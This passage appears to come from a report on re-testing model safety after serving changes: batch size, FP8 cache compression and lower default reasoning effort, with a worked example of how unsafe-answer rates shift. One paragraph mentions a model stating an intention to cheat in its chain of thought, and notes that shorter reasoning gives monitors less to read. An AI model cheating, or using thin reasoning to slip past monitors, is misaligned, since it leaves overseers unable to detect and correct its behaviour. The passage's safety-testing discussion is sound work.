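Repeating every safety test for a new batch size would be unnecessary, since batching has caused few real changes in refusals in small models. A quick comparison is still necessary, because one of Anthropic's bugs appeared only at certain batch sizes. If the wording changed in many more answers than usual, or the scores differed by more than rounding can explain, the provider would move the change up a tier and test refusals. It could also test the smallest and largest batches it expects to use, then vary the size between them with only occasional checks.

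Each model served with an FP8 cache needs its own refusal test, because models differ widely in how well their refusals hold up when the cache is compressed. If 3% of the labels flip, showing equivalence within half a percentage point takes about 10,000 prompts. Some of these prompts should come at the end of long conversations. If the model fails, the provider can keep the cache at 16 bits in the most sensitive layers and test again.

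Lowering the default reasoning effort calls for the widest set of tests, because it can affect how carefully an agent works as well as what it refuses. It may also affect monitoring of the model's chain of thought. OpenAI explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat there. At lower effort, the model writes less reasoning for a monitor to read, so the provider should check that its monitors still catch bad behaviour at the new setting.

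A provider can do most of this work before it releases the model, by testing every effort level that customers will be able to choose. Lowering the default later would then create no untested configuration, but it would change how much each setting is used. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1.0% of harmful requests at high effort and 1.5% at medium, and the new default raises the share of requests handled at medium effort from 10% to 90%. The overall rate rises from 1.05% to 1.45%, so users receive 38% more unsafe answers although both settings passed their tests. The provider can calculate this increase without another test, but someone has to do so before the change and decide whether the saving is worth it.
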